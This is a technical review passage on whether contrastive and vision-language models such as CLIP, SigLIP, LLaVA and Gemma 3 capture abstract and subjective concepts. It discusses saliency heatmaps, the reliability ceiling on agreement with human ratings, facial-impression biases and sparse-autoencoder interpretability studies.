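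The second explanation is that a heatmap can't show what the model doesn't represent. Schneider gives the example of the word "thief" for Antonello da Messina's *Calvary*, in which a thief hangs on each side of Christ. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM weakly highlighted both men, while LeGrad highlighted only the feet of the one on the right. She concludes that CLIP has no transferable visual concept of a thief. Crucifixions are rare among the photographs that dominate CLIP's training data, the men's postures are unusual, and "thief" could equally mean a masked burglar.

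This explanation is plausible, but the heatmaps don't establish it. If the survey used the same models as the box test, LeGrad's map came from a different CLIP model than the other two, so part of the inconsistency could be a difference between models. "Thief" also has the fourth-highest W of the 14 words. Participants agreed fairly well on which maps were better, which one wouldn't expect if all the maps had failed equally. (A map could have won by highlighting human figures in general, so this isn't decisive either.)

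A more basic problem is that Schneider treats the lack of a bright spot as a sign that the concept is missing. CLIP could give the whole painting a high score for "thief" or "lustful" without any one region being responsible for it. Masking the two thieves and measuring how far the score for "thief" falls would be a more direct test. For "lustful", one would first have to measure how much the participants' markings overlap, because no single heatmap could match them all if they barely overlap.

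The survey is also small. By Schneider's estimate, it had an 80 to 85 per cent chance of detecting a W of 0.30 or more, and the values for "lustful" and "Sphinx" are both below that. Some participants left rankings incomplete, and she statistically estimated the missing values from the rest of the data. This affected about 9 per cent of the individual rankings, too few to produce the difference between 0.13 and 0.58. The main limitation is that "lustful" is practically the only word for a mood or feeling in the study, and it appears with a single painting. A different painting, or a different word such as "romantic", might have given a different result.

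### Guessing captions from heatmaps alone

In an earlier user study, Giulivi and Boracchi showed participants heatmaps without the pictures. Their method compares CLIP's embeddings of many overlapping pieces of an image with dictionary definitions, so it can produce a map for any of about 7,000 concepts. The 18 participants, all students with a background in AI, each browsed the maps of four COCO photographs, then chose each photograph's caption from four options. They were right 55 times out of 72 (76.4 per cent), compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

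This is good evidence that the maps carry information about the content of the image, but not that they highlight the right regions. Participants knew which concept each map was for, so any bright area in the map for "zebra" was a reason to choose the caption with a zebra. The wrong captions came from other photographs, so knowing the general subject was often enough to pick the right one. Giulivi and Boracchi covered only physical objects and left abstract concepts to future work. If someone repeated the study with "romantic", success would likewise show that the model associates the concept with the image, not that the map locates it correctly.

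### Marking where a feeling comes from

Emotion researchers have asked people more directly about image regions. *When Saliency Meets Sentiment* (2016) describes an early attempt to predict how much each pixel contributes to the emotion a picture evokes. In that work, neither the parts that attract attention nor those that look like objects correctly predicted the emotional regions. The 2016 paper criticizes the work for using mostly landscapes, where objects might matter less.

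In *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*, Lin and Zhang (2026) measured how much people agree on which regions of an image evoke a positive or negative feeling. They asked participants to mark these regions and used the markings to test EROS, their system for editing pictures to evoke a chosen feeling. The table gives the average overlap (IoU).

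| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| two people, same picture | 0.46 |
| EROS and a person, same picture | 0.38 |
| markings from two different pictures | 0.25 |

Two people who marked the same picture shared less than half of the area that at least one of them had marked. Some of this disagreement comes from imprecise drawing. In one example, the participants all marked the boy in the centre but drew his outline differently. Markings from unrelated pictures overlap by 0.25 on the same measure, presumably because people often mark large areas near the middle. EROS improves on that baseline by about 60 per cent as much as a second person's markings do.

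Two people's markings overlapped by 0.46 on average, which is below the usual threshold of 0.50, so a heatmap for an emotional word shouldn't have to reach that threshold. The study also shows that agreement about emotional regions can be well above chance, which makes it less likely that people marked "lustful" at random. But "positive" and "negative" are much broader than "lustful" or "romantic", and EROS's regions come from a system built for emotion, so the result is weak evidence about CLIP's heatmaps.

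The same study suggests why marking a region may miss part of what causes a feeling. Lin and Zhang had EROS extract recurring combinations from a large set of images with emotion labels. Some things, such as "woman", "tree" and "fruit", appeared in both positive and negative combinations. "Dog" became strongly negative when combined with an abandoned car and a shattered window. Someone asked to mark the source of the feeling in such a picture might outline only the dog.

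## How closely contrastive models agree with people on abstract and subjective labels

Most comparisons between models and people use a label or rating for the whole picture rather than for regions of it. This avoids having to decide where to draw an outline, but people disagree about whole pictures too. If some viewers call the dinner photograph beautiful and others call it a cliché, no single answer is correct, and a model can't match everyone. Researchers usually compare the model with the mean of several people's ratings. That mean depends partly on who took part, so even an ideal model wouldn't correlate with it perfectly.

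### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose ten people rate 200 photographs, including the dinner, for how romantic they are. The mean rating $R$ of a picture is the sum of two parts, $R = T + E$. Here $T$ is the mean that a very large group of similar people would give, and $E$ is the error from asking only ten. The reliability $\rho$ of the mean ratings is the share of their variance that comes from $T$:

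$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Researchers can estimate how reliable the mean human ratings are by randomly splitting the raters into two halves, correlating the halves' mean ratings across the pictures, and adjusting the result because each half has fewer raters than the full group.

The error $E$ comes from the choice of raters, so a model's scores $M$ can't predict it. The covariance of $M$ with $R$ is therefore the same as its covariance with $T$, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

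$$\mathrm{corr}(M, R) = \sqrt{\rho}\;\mathrm{corr}(M, T) \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

If the reliability is 0.64, no model can be expected to correlate with the mean ratings at more than 0.8. A model whose scores for "romantic" correlate at 0.6 reaches 75 per cent of that maximum (0.6/0.8), but it explains only 56 per cent of the variance that a model could explain (0.36/0.64). It therefore matters which figure a paper reports.

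The ceiling applies to the mean, and one can raise it without anyone agreeing more. If $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one person's ratings, the mean of $k$ people has a reliability of

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table applies it to people whose ratings correlate with each other at only 0.15.

| Raters per picture | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling |
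|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

With 100 raters, a model could match the mean rating almost perfectly and still correlate at only about 0.39 with any one viewer's ratings. A model that correlates highly with the mean rating for "beautiful" may therefore be poor at predicting the ratings of someone who finds candlelight a cliché.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement when people choose categories instead of giving ratings. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a SigLIP model to label the perceived race or ethnicity of people in pictures, and had two people label 648 images for comparison. The classifier's average kappa with a person was 0.638, close to the 0.654 between the two people,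 so by this measure it has almost no room to improve.

A model can agree with each person more often than people agree with each other by always giving the most common answer.

### Pictures of abstract nouns

Many tests of abstract nouns have no mean human rating to compare with. A Flickr picture is tagged "freedom" because one user typed it, and nobody knows how many others would have done the same. In a separate 2024 test, Tater and colleagues checked whether SigLIP's label for a picture was the user's tag or a related word, such as a synonym, a broader term, another member of the same category or an associated word. Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025) later wrote in *AbsVis* that SigLIP often predicted a related word but was less consistent at predicting the exact tag, particularly for abstract concepts.

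Whether a related word is an error depends on the relation. Suppose a user tagged the dinner photograph "love" and SigLIP's label is "romance". Exact matching counts this as a failure, although most people would accept the answer. Accepting every related word would also give the model credit for "breakfast" when the tag is "dinner", since both are meals. Exact matching therefore probably underestimates agreement, while accepting every related word probably overestimates it. Concrete nouns also had many suitable alternatives, so exact tags are a doubtful standard even for "table".

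Pictures of the same abstract noun also tend to look less alike than pictures of the same concrete noun. In their study of about 1,000 nouns, Tater and colleagues compared every picture with all the others and counted how many of its 25 most similar pictures belonged to the same noun. The table gives the average percentages for three kinds of visual features. The SimCLR model learned to match differently altered views of the same picture, and the vision transformer learned to recognise ImageNet's object categories.

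| Features | Bing, abstract | Bing, concrete | Flickr, abstract | Flickr, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 0.68 | 0.96 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| SimCLR | 0.65 | 1.49 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| vision transformer | 2.83 | 26.44 | 3.71 | 6.67 |

Picking neighbours at random would give about 0.1 per cent. Abstract nouns reach 2.83 per cent in Bing's search results, which is well above chance but less than an eighth of the figure for concrete nouns. The vision transformer's training on objects may have favoured concrete nouns, though only 36 of the nouns match ImageNet categories. Much of the concrete nouns' advantage disappears with Flickr's noisier tags, and abstract nouns do better there when only colour is used.

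These figures show how hard it would be to label pictures of abstract nouns by general visual resemblance. They don't measure CLIP or SigLIP, because none of the features used came from training with text. Training on captions could help a contrastive model by giving similar embeddings to pictures that look nothing alike.

Tater and colleagues identified five reasons why pictures of the same noun differ. The noun may have several senses, as "cone" does. The setting may change, as when bananas hang on a tree. People may picture the same idea differently. Popular culture may change what a word brings to mind, so that "office" suggests the television series. A noun such as "intention" may have no distinctive look, so people often write the word in the picture.

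That last habit can mislead tests of contrastive models. CLIP responds strongly to written words, so it would probably give a picture with "INTENTION" printed across it a high score for "intention". The score would match the tag even if CLIP didn't associate the concept with any kind of scene. A test could avoid this by removing such pictures or blanking out the text.

People don't necessarily recover the tags either. Tater and colleagues asked people to say in one word what a picture showed. For a picture tagged "equality" that showed six colourful hands, 27 of 39 responses referred to the colours. A model that answered "colours" would have agreed with most of the participants but been wrong according to the tag. People also disagree about how well a word fits a picture when they are given the word. In *AbsVis*, five people judged how well pictures represented abstract concepts, and their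 agreement was only 0.19 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

### Abstract labels for artworks

ARTstract is a dataset for abstract concepts in art and advertising. Martinez Pandiani, Lazzari and Presutti (2024), in *Stitching Gaps*, used 14,795 of its pictures, with the labels "comfort", "danger", "death", "fitness", "freedom", "power" and "safety". The labels come from clusters of words in existing tags and descriptions. The cluster for "freedom" includes "liberty" and also "america", which a viewer in another country might not expect.

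Their measure was the macro F1 score. For each label, one computes precision, the share of pictures given the label that should have it, and recall, the share of pictures with the label that the model found. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and the macro F1 is its average over the seven labels. Someone who guessed each label equally often would get at most about 0.14.

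| Input to the classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional network) | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional network) | 0.24 |
| vision transformer | 0.30 |
| knowledge graph | 0.22 |
| knowledge graph, relative version | 0.27 |
| knowledge graph and vision transformer, both relative | 0.33 |

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues built the knowledge graph from descriptions of each picture, not its pixels. They ran eight existing tools on each picture to record details such as its objects, main colours, art style and a short caption, then linked the results to a database of common-sense knowledge. They deleted entries that contained the label words so the classifier couldn't look up the answer. The relative version represents each picture as a list of its similarities to 700 training pictures, 100 per label.

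A graph of this kind scores 0.27, close to the vision transformer's 0.30. Much of these classifiers' performance may therefore come from recognisable things that tend to accompany a label, such as skulls with "death". However, the graph also includes more than visible things, because one of the tools predicts the emotion a picture evokes and was trained on people's responses to artworks.

In earlier tests on a version with "excitement" as an eighth label, all the convolutional networks did poorly on "power". Their errors also tended to fall on a single label, which was "danger" for one network and "excitement" for another. This looks more like a failure to learn the labels than a reasonable difference in interpretation.

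Some of the other errors may well be reasonable. A painting of a battle could suit "danger", "death" and "power", but only one of them counts as correct. To find the highest attainable score, several people would have to choose among the seven labels for the same pictures. Without that, 0.33 could be a third of the attainable score or most of it.

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues didn't test a contrastive model, so these scores are only a baseline for CLIP. A zero-shot test would be easy to run with seven prompts, but the softmax would force the same artificial choice between labels.

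### Beauty and felt emotion

Many people have rated images for beauty and for the emotions they evoke, so the ceiling on a model's agreement with people can be measured. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) used such ratings to test 180 vision models. Most of the models were trained only on images or on images with object or scene labels, and none was trained to predict feelings.

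For each layer of a network, the team fitted a linear regression that predicts a picture's mean rating from the network's activations. They predicted each picture's rating using a regression fitted to the other pictures, then correlated the predictions with the real means. The pictures came from two sets. OASIS has 900 photographs rated for arousal (how stirring the picture is), valence (how pleasant it is) and beauty. The other set, from earlier work by Edward Vessel, has 562 images rated only for beauty.

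The table gives averages for 72 networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. Explainable variance is the variance in the mean ratings that doesn't come from disagreement between raters.

| Rating | Correlation with the mean | Reliability | Explainable variance explained, as published | Using the ceiling $\sqrt{\rho}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arousal, OASIS | 0.69 | 0.96 | 51% | 49% |
| valence, OASIS | 0.66 | 0.99 | 45% | 45% |
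| beauty, OASIS | 0.75 | 0.99 | 57% | 56% |
| beauty, Vessel | 0.67 | 0.86 | 61% | 52% |

The last two columns differ because Conwell and colleagues treat the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation, whereas the formula above gives its square root. Using the square root makes little difference for OASIS, where the reliability is close to 1, but lowers the figure for the Vessel images from 61 to 52 per cent. The average over all four rows falls from 53.5 to about 51 per cent, so the claim that such models explain a majority of the explainable variance holds only narrowly for the average network. The claim is safer for the best network, which reached 73 per cent on the published measure.

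These predictions were often closer to the group's mean than individual people's ratings were. For the Vessel images, one person's ratings correlated with the mean of everyone else's at 0.46 on average, and no participant was as typical of the group as the average network. But for valence, only 17 per cent of participants were less typical than the network. The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the regression learned from the group's mean ratings while each participant gave a personal opinion.

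The information seems to come from what the networks learned about objects and scenes. Every trained network predicted the ratings better than its untrained counterpart, and the deepest layers predicted them best. Networks trained on images without category labels did as well as those trained with labels. So a network can achieve a substantial correlation with beauty ratings without captions or the word "beautiful".

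This matters for aesthetic predictors, which score how attractive a picture is. A predictor built on CLIP typically feeds the image embedding to a small model fitted to people's ratings, much as Conwell and colleagues did with their networks. A good result shows that the embedding contains information useful for predicting those ratings, but not that the similarity score for "a beautiful photo" agrees with people. That score also depends on the text encoder, which the predictor never uses, and on how people use "beautiful" in captions.

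A predictor also reproduces the taste of the people who supplied its ratings. If they were keen photographers tired of pictures of candlelit tables, it would probably give the dinner a low score, whatever other viewers thought. Auditing it would require ratings from another group and a separate ceiling for each group. A single correlation over both groups could hide that the predictor agrees well with only one of them.

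More recent work compares models' direct answers with people's ratings. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), for instance, asked nine vision-language models to judge the emotions evoked by pictures from three rated collections, without training them on the ratings.

### A shared response or the features that go with it

If CLIP's scores for "romantic" matched people's ratings, CLIP might have learned a response that people share, in which case its scores could also match their ratings of unfamiliar kinds of romantic scene. Or it might have learned visible features that go with high ratings, such as candles, dim light and couples at small tables.

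Conwell and colleagues' results make the second reading hard to dismiss, since visual features from networks with no training on feelings or language predicted people's ratings well. But the regression used those ratings to learn which features go with beauty, and an object-recognition network cannot rank pictures by beauty without them. CLIP can rank pictures from the word alone. If its ranking agrees with people's, CLIP must have learned from captions which pictures the word suits, although it may still have done so through visual cues such as candles and dim light.

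A fairer test would measure what CLIP adds to a vision-only model. Suppose CLIP's score correlates with the ratings at 0.60, a vision-only prediction correlates with them at 0.55, and the two correlate with each other at 0.80. The partial correlation between CLIP and the ratings, with the vision-only prediction held constant, is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.55 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.55^2)(1 - 0.80^2)}} = 0.32$$

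CLIP then explains about a tenth of the variance that the vision-only model leaves unexplained. If the vision-only prediction correlated with the ratings at 0.75 instead, the numerator would be zero, and CLIP would add nothing to that prediction even though its own correlation with the ratings would still be 0.60.

Even a partial correlation of 0.32 could come from features that the vision-only model missed. Stronger evidence would come from pictures that keep the usual features but get different ratings from people. One could photograph a couple at a candlelit table, then photograph them again with divorce papers between the glasses. Most people would presumably rate the second picture as much less romantic. If CLIP's score barely changed, it depended mostly on the candle and the table. A large drop would suggest that CLIP responds to the scene as people do, though it might instead have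 learned that paperwork is seldom romantic.

Pictures of abstract nouns such as "romance" or "freedom" vary so much that no small set of features covers them. A model would need either very many separate associations or something more general to agree with people across the whole range. SigLIP tends to give related words, which is consistent with both possibilities.

### First impressions of faces

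Agreement between models and people is easiest to misread when the images are of faces. People form opinions within moments about whether a stranger in a photograph is trustworthy, and a model can learn to reproduce those opinions. Even a perfect correlation would not be evidence of whether the stranger is trustworthy, because the model is compared only with people's impressions.

Gulati (2025) studied how beauty filters influence people's ratings of traits including intelligence and trustworthiness. A filter changes only the picture, so any change it causes in someone's intelligence rating reflects a change in the impression they give, not in their actual intelligence.

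*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested which features of a face influence CLIP's scores for such traits. The 18,000 computer-generated faces came from 100 starting faces, each in six versions (Asian, Black and white women and men), with 30 variations per version in age, smile, lighting or pose. Only one attribute changes at a time, so a change in the score must come from that attribute, unless the image generator also altered something else.

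They couldn't use the raw similarity scores, because CLIP already scored the groups differently on a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a person". The scores were highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men. The team therefore measured how much an adjective adds to the neutral prompt. For "friendly" and an image $I$ this is

$$\Delta(I) = s(I, \text{"a photo of a friendly person"}) - s(I, \text{"a photo of a person"})$$

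where $s$ is the similarity score. They used several prompt templates to make the results more robust.

Scores for positive traits generally rose as a face went from frowning to smiling. Hausladen and colleagues see this as human-like social perception, and people do tend to judge smiling faces more favourably. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Swapping one generated person for another within the same demographic group had the largest effect.

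By contrast, changes in lighting and pose that raised the scores for positive traits usually raised those for negative traits too, with correlations of 0.93 for lighting and 0.79 for pose. A well-lit face may be easier to match with any description of a person. A high score for "trustworthy" therefore needs to be compared with the score for "untrustworthy" before it can count as evidence of a favourable impression.

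Other patterns seem less like human judgments. Smiling lowered scores for negative social traits such as dishonesty only in men, and it raised them for Asian and Black women. Black women got the most extreme scores on many measures. Their competence scores were the lowest of all six groups when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most.

Hausladen and colleagues compared their results on age with an earlier study in which people rated white women as less warm in middle age than in youth. CLIP's scores showed this decline for Black women but not for white women. The earlier study found no change for white men, whereas CLIP scored older men as warmer.

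The experiment could not measure how closely CLIP's scores correlate with human ratings, because nobody rated the traits of these 18,000 faces. It instead compares CLIP's scores with general findings from other studies that used other pictures, and it covers only one version of CLIP. The experiment provides good evidence that visible features such as a smile drive the scores, but mixed evidence on whether CLIP weights those features as people do.

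*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 CLIP models from three families with human first impressions of faces from the One Million Impressions dataset. All three families reflected human biases, and the more widely people shared a bias, the more strongly the models reflected it. The size of the training dataset also mattered.

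The link with shared opinion fits the idea that CLIP learns a common human response, because captions written by people who agree would give it a more consistent signal. It also fits the idea that CLIP picks up on visible cues, since people may agree most about traits with an obvious cue, such as a smile for "happy".

The ceiling alone can produce such a link. Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.75 with the shared impression $T$ for each of two traits. If the mean ratings have a reliability of 0.64 for one trait and 0.25 for the other, the observed correlations will be 0.60 and 0.38. The model would seem to have learned the first trait much better, although the whole difference comes from the reliability of the ratings. Researchers therefore have to divide each correlation by its ceiling before treating agreement between people as a cause of what CLIP learns.

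## Abstract concepts in models that generate text

A text-generating model can produce the word "romantic" for a photograph, while a contrastive model can only score how well the word matches it. The text-generating model may produce the word because the picture matches "romantic" or because it has learned from text that candlelit dinners for two are romantic. The output is the same in both cases, so telling which one happened takes extra work.

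### From patches to words

In models such as LLaVA and Gemma 3, an image encoder turns the photograph into one list of numbers per patch. A connector, often a single learned matrix $P$, converts each patch's list $v_i$ into a list $e_i$ of the length that the language model uses for fragments of text:

$$e_i = P v_i$$

The language model processes the sequence $e_1, \dots, e_n$ together with the user's question, as if all of it were text. It then computes a probability for every possible next text fragment, adds one of these fragments to its answer, and repeats.

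Developers train the encoder beforehand and often leave it unchanged while they train the connector. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a connector on 595,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 further examples, keeping the encoder and language model fixed. By comparison, CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs. A connector trained on so little data probably passes on associations more than it creates them. An association between the dinner and "romantic" could come from the encoder, which may have learned it from captions, or from the language model, which has processed far more writing about love than any caption contains.

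### Read from the picture or inferred from a list

One way to separate the two is to replace the photograph with a list of what it shows. Suppose someone asks a model "Is this a romantic scene?" and records the probability of "yes" for four inputs. The numbers are invented. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

| Input with the question | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds |
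|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| the words "a candle, two people, dinner" | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| the dinner photograph | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| the same dinner, with the couple looking away from each other | 0.30 | −0.85 |

The photograph raises the log-odds by 3.58, and the list alone raises them by 3.04, or 85 per cent as much. The list of objects would therefore be enough for the model to infer "romantic", but the comparison does not show that the model uses anything like it when it has the photograph.

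The last row gives better evidence, because the probability of "yes" falls from 0.80 to 0.30 even though the list fits both photographs equally well. The model must therefore be using something that the list leaves out. A longer list that mentioned where the couple are looking might explain the difference. Whether a judgement counts as "inferred" thus depends on how detailed the description is, and a sufficiently detailed description could reproduce almost any judgement about a picture. Finding out which route the model takes requires examining or changing what happens inside it.

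### Making pictures from concept vectors

Earlier studies found that images and text have similar representations only in the middle and late layers of the language model. If so, abstract words would probably depend on much processing by the language model. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* by working backwards from words to pictures, using the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model.

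They first passed a word $w$ through the model and recorded its activations $h_\ell(w)$ at layer $\ell$. From these they subtracted $b_\ell$, the average for 100 assorted words, to remove what all words have in common. Starting from a plain grey image, they then adjusted the picture $I$ to make its representation at that layer point in the same direction:

$$r_\ell(w) = h_\ell(w) - b_\ell, \qquad I^* = \arg\max_I\, \cos\big(r_\ell(I), r_\ell(w)\big)$$

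Here $r_\ell(I)$ is a weighted average over the patches, with more weight on patches that resemble the concept and patches near the middle of the picture. Unrestricted changes to pixels tend to produce noise that works only on that model. To avoid this, the team built the picture from coarse and fine layers at once and shifted it randomly during the 600 optimisation steps.

As an independent check, GPT-5 was asked to name the subject of each picture in one word, with the category as a hint, as in "What animal is in the image?". The table shows approximate recognition rates for pictures made from layers 1, 5 and 10 of the 34-layer model under study.

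| Category | Examples | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| seasons | winter | 50–75% |
| animals | octopus, giraffe | 40–50% |
| activities | reading, dancing | 40–50% |
| emotions | love, fear, sadness | 30–60% |
| emotion adjectives | loving person | around 25% |
| school subjects | philosophy, geometry | around 25% |
| sensory words | loud, sweet | around 25% |
| nationalities | French, Japanese | near 0 |

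At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70 per cent of the seasons. It also recognised emotions surprisingly often, given that emotion words name nothing visible. The language model has done very little processing by this layer, so at least some of the link between pictures and emotion words probably comes from the encoder and the connector.

The result for emotions is weaker than it looks, though, because Wybitul and colleagues tested only five emotion words. Someone who answered "happiness" every time would be right for one emotion in five. They argue that guessing can't explain the high rates because most categories have dozens or hundreds of possible answers. That holds for animals, but not for emotions or for seasons, of which there are only four. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, and it recognised hardly any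 of the emotions.

Many of the pictures also contained written words describing the concept, even at layer 1. The team didn't count these pictures, so some of the "love" pictures may have been recognisable only because of the words in them. That would still link image and text, but through spelling rather than through scenes that people associate with love.

A failure proves little either way, because the optimisation may have missed a suitable picture. For instance, recognition collapsed in layers 15 and 20 of Gemma 3, but it did not when the team repeated the test for animals on InternVL 3, another open model.

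### Features that respond to both text and images

A shared representation can also be a single feature that responds to a concept in either text or images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported such features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the model's activations for text alone, yet many features also responded to images. Features responded to both concrete instances and abstract discussions of a concept, and changing these features steered the model's output in the expected direction.

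In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) tried to count the multimodal features in LLaVA-NeXT. They used an autoencoder with 131,072 features and examined the first 5,000. For each feature, a larger model separately described what was common to the five images and to the five texts that activated it most strongly. They counted a feature as multimodal if both descriptions existed and two text encoders rated them as similar enough.

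This gave 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and only 132 multimodal ones. The number of multimodal features depends heavily on the similarity threshold. Of the 249 features with two descriptions, 223 passed at 0.7, 132 at the chosen 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The examples of multimodal features are concrete, such as breakfast food and kayaking.

The procedure probably undercounts abstract features. Image descriptions were supposed to state what is visible and avoid "interpretive language", although the instructions gave "actions related to joy or happiness" as an acceptable answer. A romance feature might therefore be described as "candlelit tables" based on its images and "love and anniversaries" based on its texts. The similarity between these descriptions could easily fall below 0.8, and the feature would then count as visual or textual even though it responds to the same idea in images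 and text. The low count therefore isn't good evidence that LLaVA-NeXT represents abstract ideas separately in text and images.

Lanza and colleagues also raised one feature of each kind while the model wrote a story. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, but they make no causal claim because they tested only one feature of each kind.

### Training the connector to use labelled features

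Kravets and colleagues' method, VISTA, is designed to make the patches readable through the language model's own features. It uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers have already trained on a language model's text activations, and whose features already have labels. While training the connector, it adds a penalty for patches that these autoencoders can't reproduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell) - e^\ell \big\rVert^2$$

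The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. In the second term, $e^\ell$ denotes the patches' activations at layer $\ell$ of the language model, $\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies.

To see whether the labels fit, the team took the three most active features for each image at each layer and used a language model to check whether at least one of their labels described something in the picture. With Gemma 2 and the image encoder DINOv2, the added penalty roughly tripled the share of matches. But this alignment comes from the training objective, so it doesn't show that an ordinary connector produces anything similar. Without the penalty, the patches came to resemble text only in the last layers of Gemma 2 and in no layer of Llama 3.1.

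How often features were active at the location of their objects depended heavily on the encoder. The team checked how often the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the box around that object. With the smallest Gemma 2 model, it did so 93 per cent of the time for DINOv2 but only 20 per cent for CLIP. It would therefore not be surprising if a "candle" feature in a model with a CLIP encoder were active on a patch of dark wall. The check excluded labels for abstract or very broad concepts because they have no boxes.

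VISTA also allows edits to single patches. In tests on 100 photographs with DINOv2, the team replaced one object with another by adding the new object's feature to the patches of the old one. The model's description changed as intended in 87 cases, though 28 of these descriptions also included invented details. With a connector trained without the penalty, the same edit failed in 97 of 100.

There are only a few examples for abstract concepts. When Kravets and colleagues added a "sadness" feature to the patches covering a dog playing with a football, the model stopped describing the dog as happy. Adding "danger" to another dog's patches changed the model's output from "safe to approach" to "not safe to approach". These edits show that adding a language feature to image patches can change an abstract judgement, but not that the model uses that feature for unedited photographs. Injecting "danger"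 into a language model could produce a warning even if no real photograph ever activated the feature.

Removing a feature would be more informative for the dinner. One could subtract "candle" from the patches showing the candle and ask again whether the scene is romantic. If the probability of "yes" fell sharply, the judgement would depend at least partly on the model's recognition of a candle. If the probability hardly changed, the model might be relying on the warm light or the couple. The result would need careful interpretation, because deleting a feature can add a new object to the model's description. When the team removed the cat feature from an image of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead.

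### Which abstract concepts people and models name

People rarely choose the same abstract concept when asked to name one in a picture. For *AbsVis*, Tater and colleagues showed each of 675 photographs to five people, who each named three concepts it conveyed and gave a short reason for each one. The researchers asked them to summarise ideas, emotions or feelings rather than name people or objects. Only about 10 per cent of the 15 concepts for a typical picture came from more than one person.

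Two text-generating models with 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, received the same instructions. About 24 per cent of LLaVA's concepts and 30 per cent of Qwen's also appeared among the people's answers for the same picture. These figures can't be compared directly with the 10 per cent, because each model concept could match any of 15 human answers. The models did more than list objects. On the five-point concreteness scale, LLaVA's words averaged 2.2, while Qwen's and the people's both averaged 2.8.

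The team then asked other people which concepts best represented each of 63 pictures. Most pictures had ten candidate concepts, six from people only, two from models only and two from both. The table shows how often the winning concept came from each source, first for the concepts alone and then for the concepts with their explanations.

| Source of the top choice | Concept alone | With explanation |
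|---|---|---|
| both people and models | 26 | 39 |
| models only | 24 | 18 |
| people only | 13 | 6 |

Concepts that only people had given made up about 60 per cent of the candidates but won 21 per cent of the time. Tater and colleagues suggest that the most recognisable human answers were in the shared group, leaving the more personal ones in the human-only group. For example, someone may have a good reason for writing "regret" under the dinner photograph that a stranger would not guess.

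People also preferred the models' explanations. When a shared concept won, the better-rated explanation came from a model 31 times and from a person 8 times. Human explanations averaged 12 words, Qwen's 20 and LLaVA's 28, and longer explanations tended to rank higher (rank correlation of magnitude 0.44). Some of the models' advantage may come from fluency or detail rather than better insight into the picture.

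The models' preferences followed people's fairly well. The rank correlation for concepts was 0.71 for LLaVA and 0.78 for Qwen, and for explanations it was 0.75 and 0.79. People's combined preferences were highly consistent, with a correlation of 0.88 between two halves of the judgements on concepts, so disagreement among people doesn't explain all of the remaining difference. People agreed well here even though their answers overlapped little in the first task, which may be because they can often agree on which of several suggested words suits a picture without having thought of the same word themselves.

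Tater and colleagues also tried to improve the models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. They measured the result as a margin:

$$m = \log p(\text{preferred}) - \log p(\text{rejected})$$

The average margin rose from −1.89 to 0.70 for LLaVA and from 0.63 to 1.11 for Qwen. People wrote the explanations, but Qwen ranked them for LLaVA's training and testing, and LLaVA ranked them for Qwen's. The experiment shows that one model can learn another's preferences among explanations, but it does not show whether people would like the new answers better.

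### Spelling out the parts of an abstract concept

A model can still have difficulty when it is told which concept to look for. For *What Makes a Maze Look Like a Maze?*, Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2024) collected 180 photographs for 12 concepts and asked three questions about each photograph. The concepts are abstract in the sense that many different arrangements can fit them. A maze can have walls made of coffee beans, and a "table setting for two" doesn't require any particular objects.

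Deep Schema Grounding makes the inference from parts to concept explicit. A language model first splits the concept into components, such as a maze's layout, walls, entry and exit. A text-generating vision-language model then identifies each component in the picture, starting with the most concrete. It receives these answers as text along with the final question. The method raised GPT-4o's score by 6.6 percentage points, from about 67 to 73 per cent, with a gain of 10 points on counting questions.

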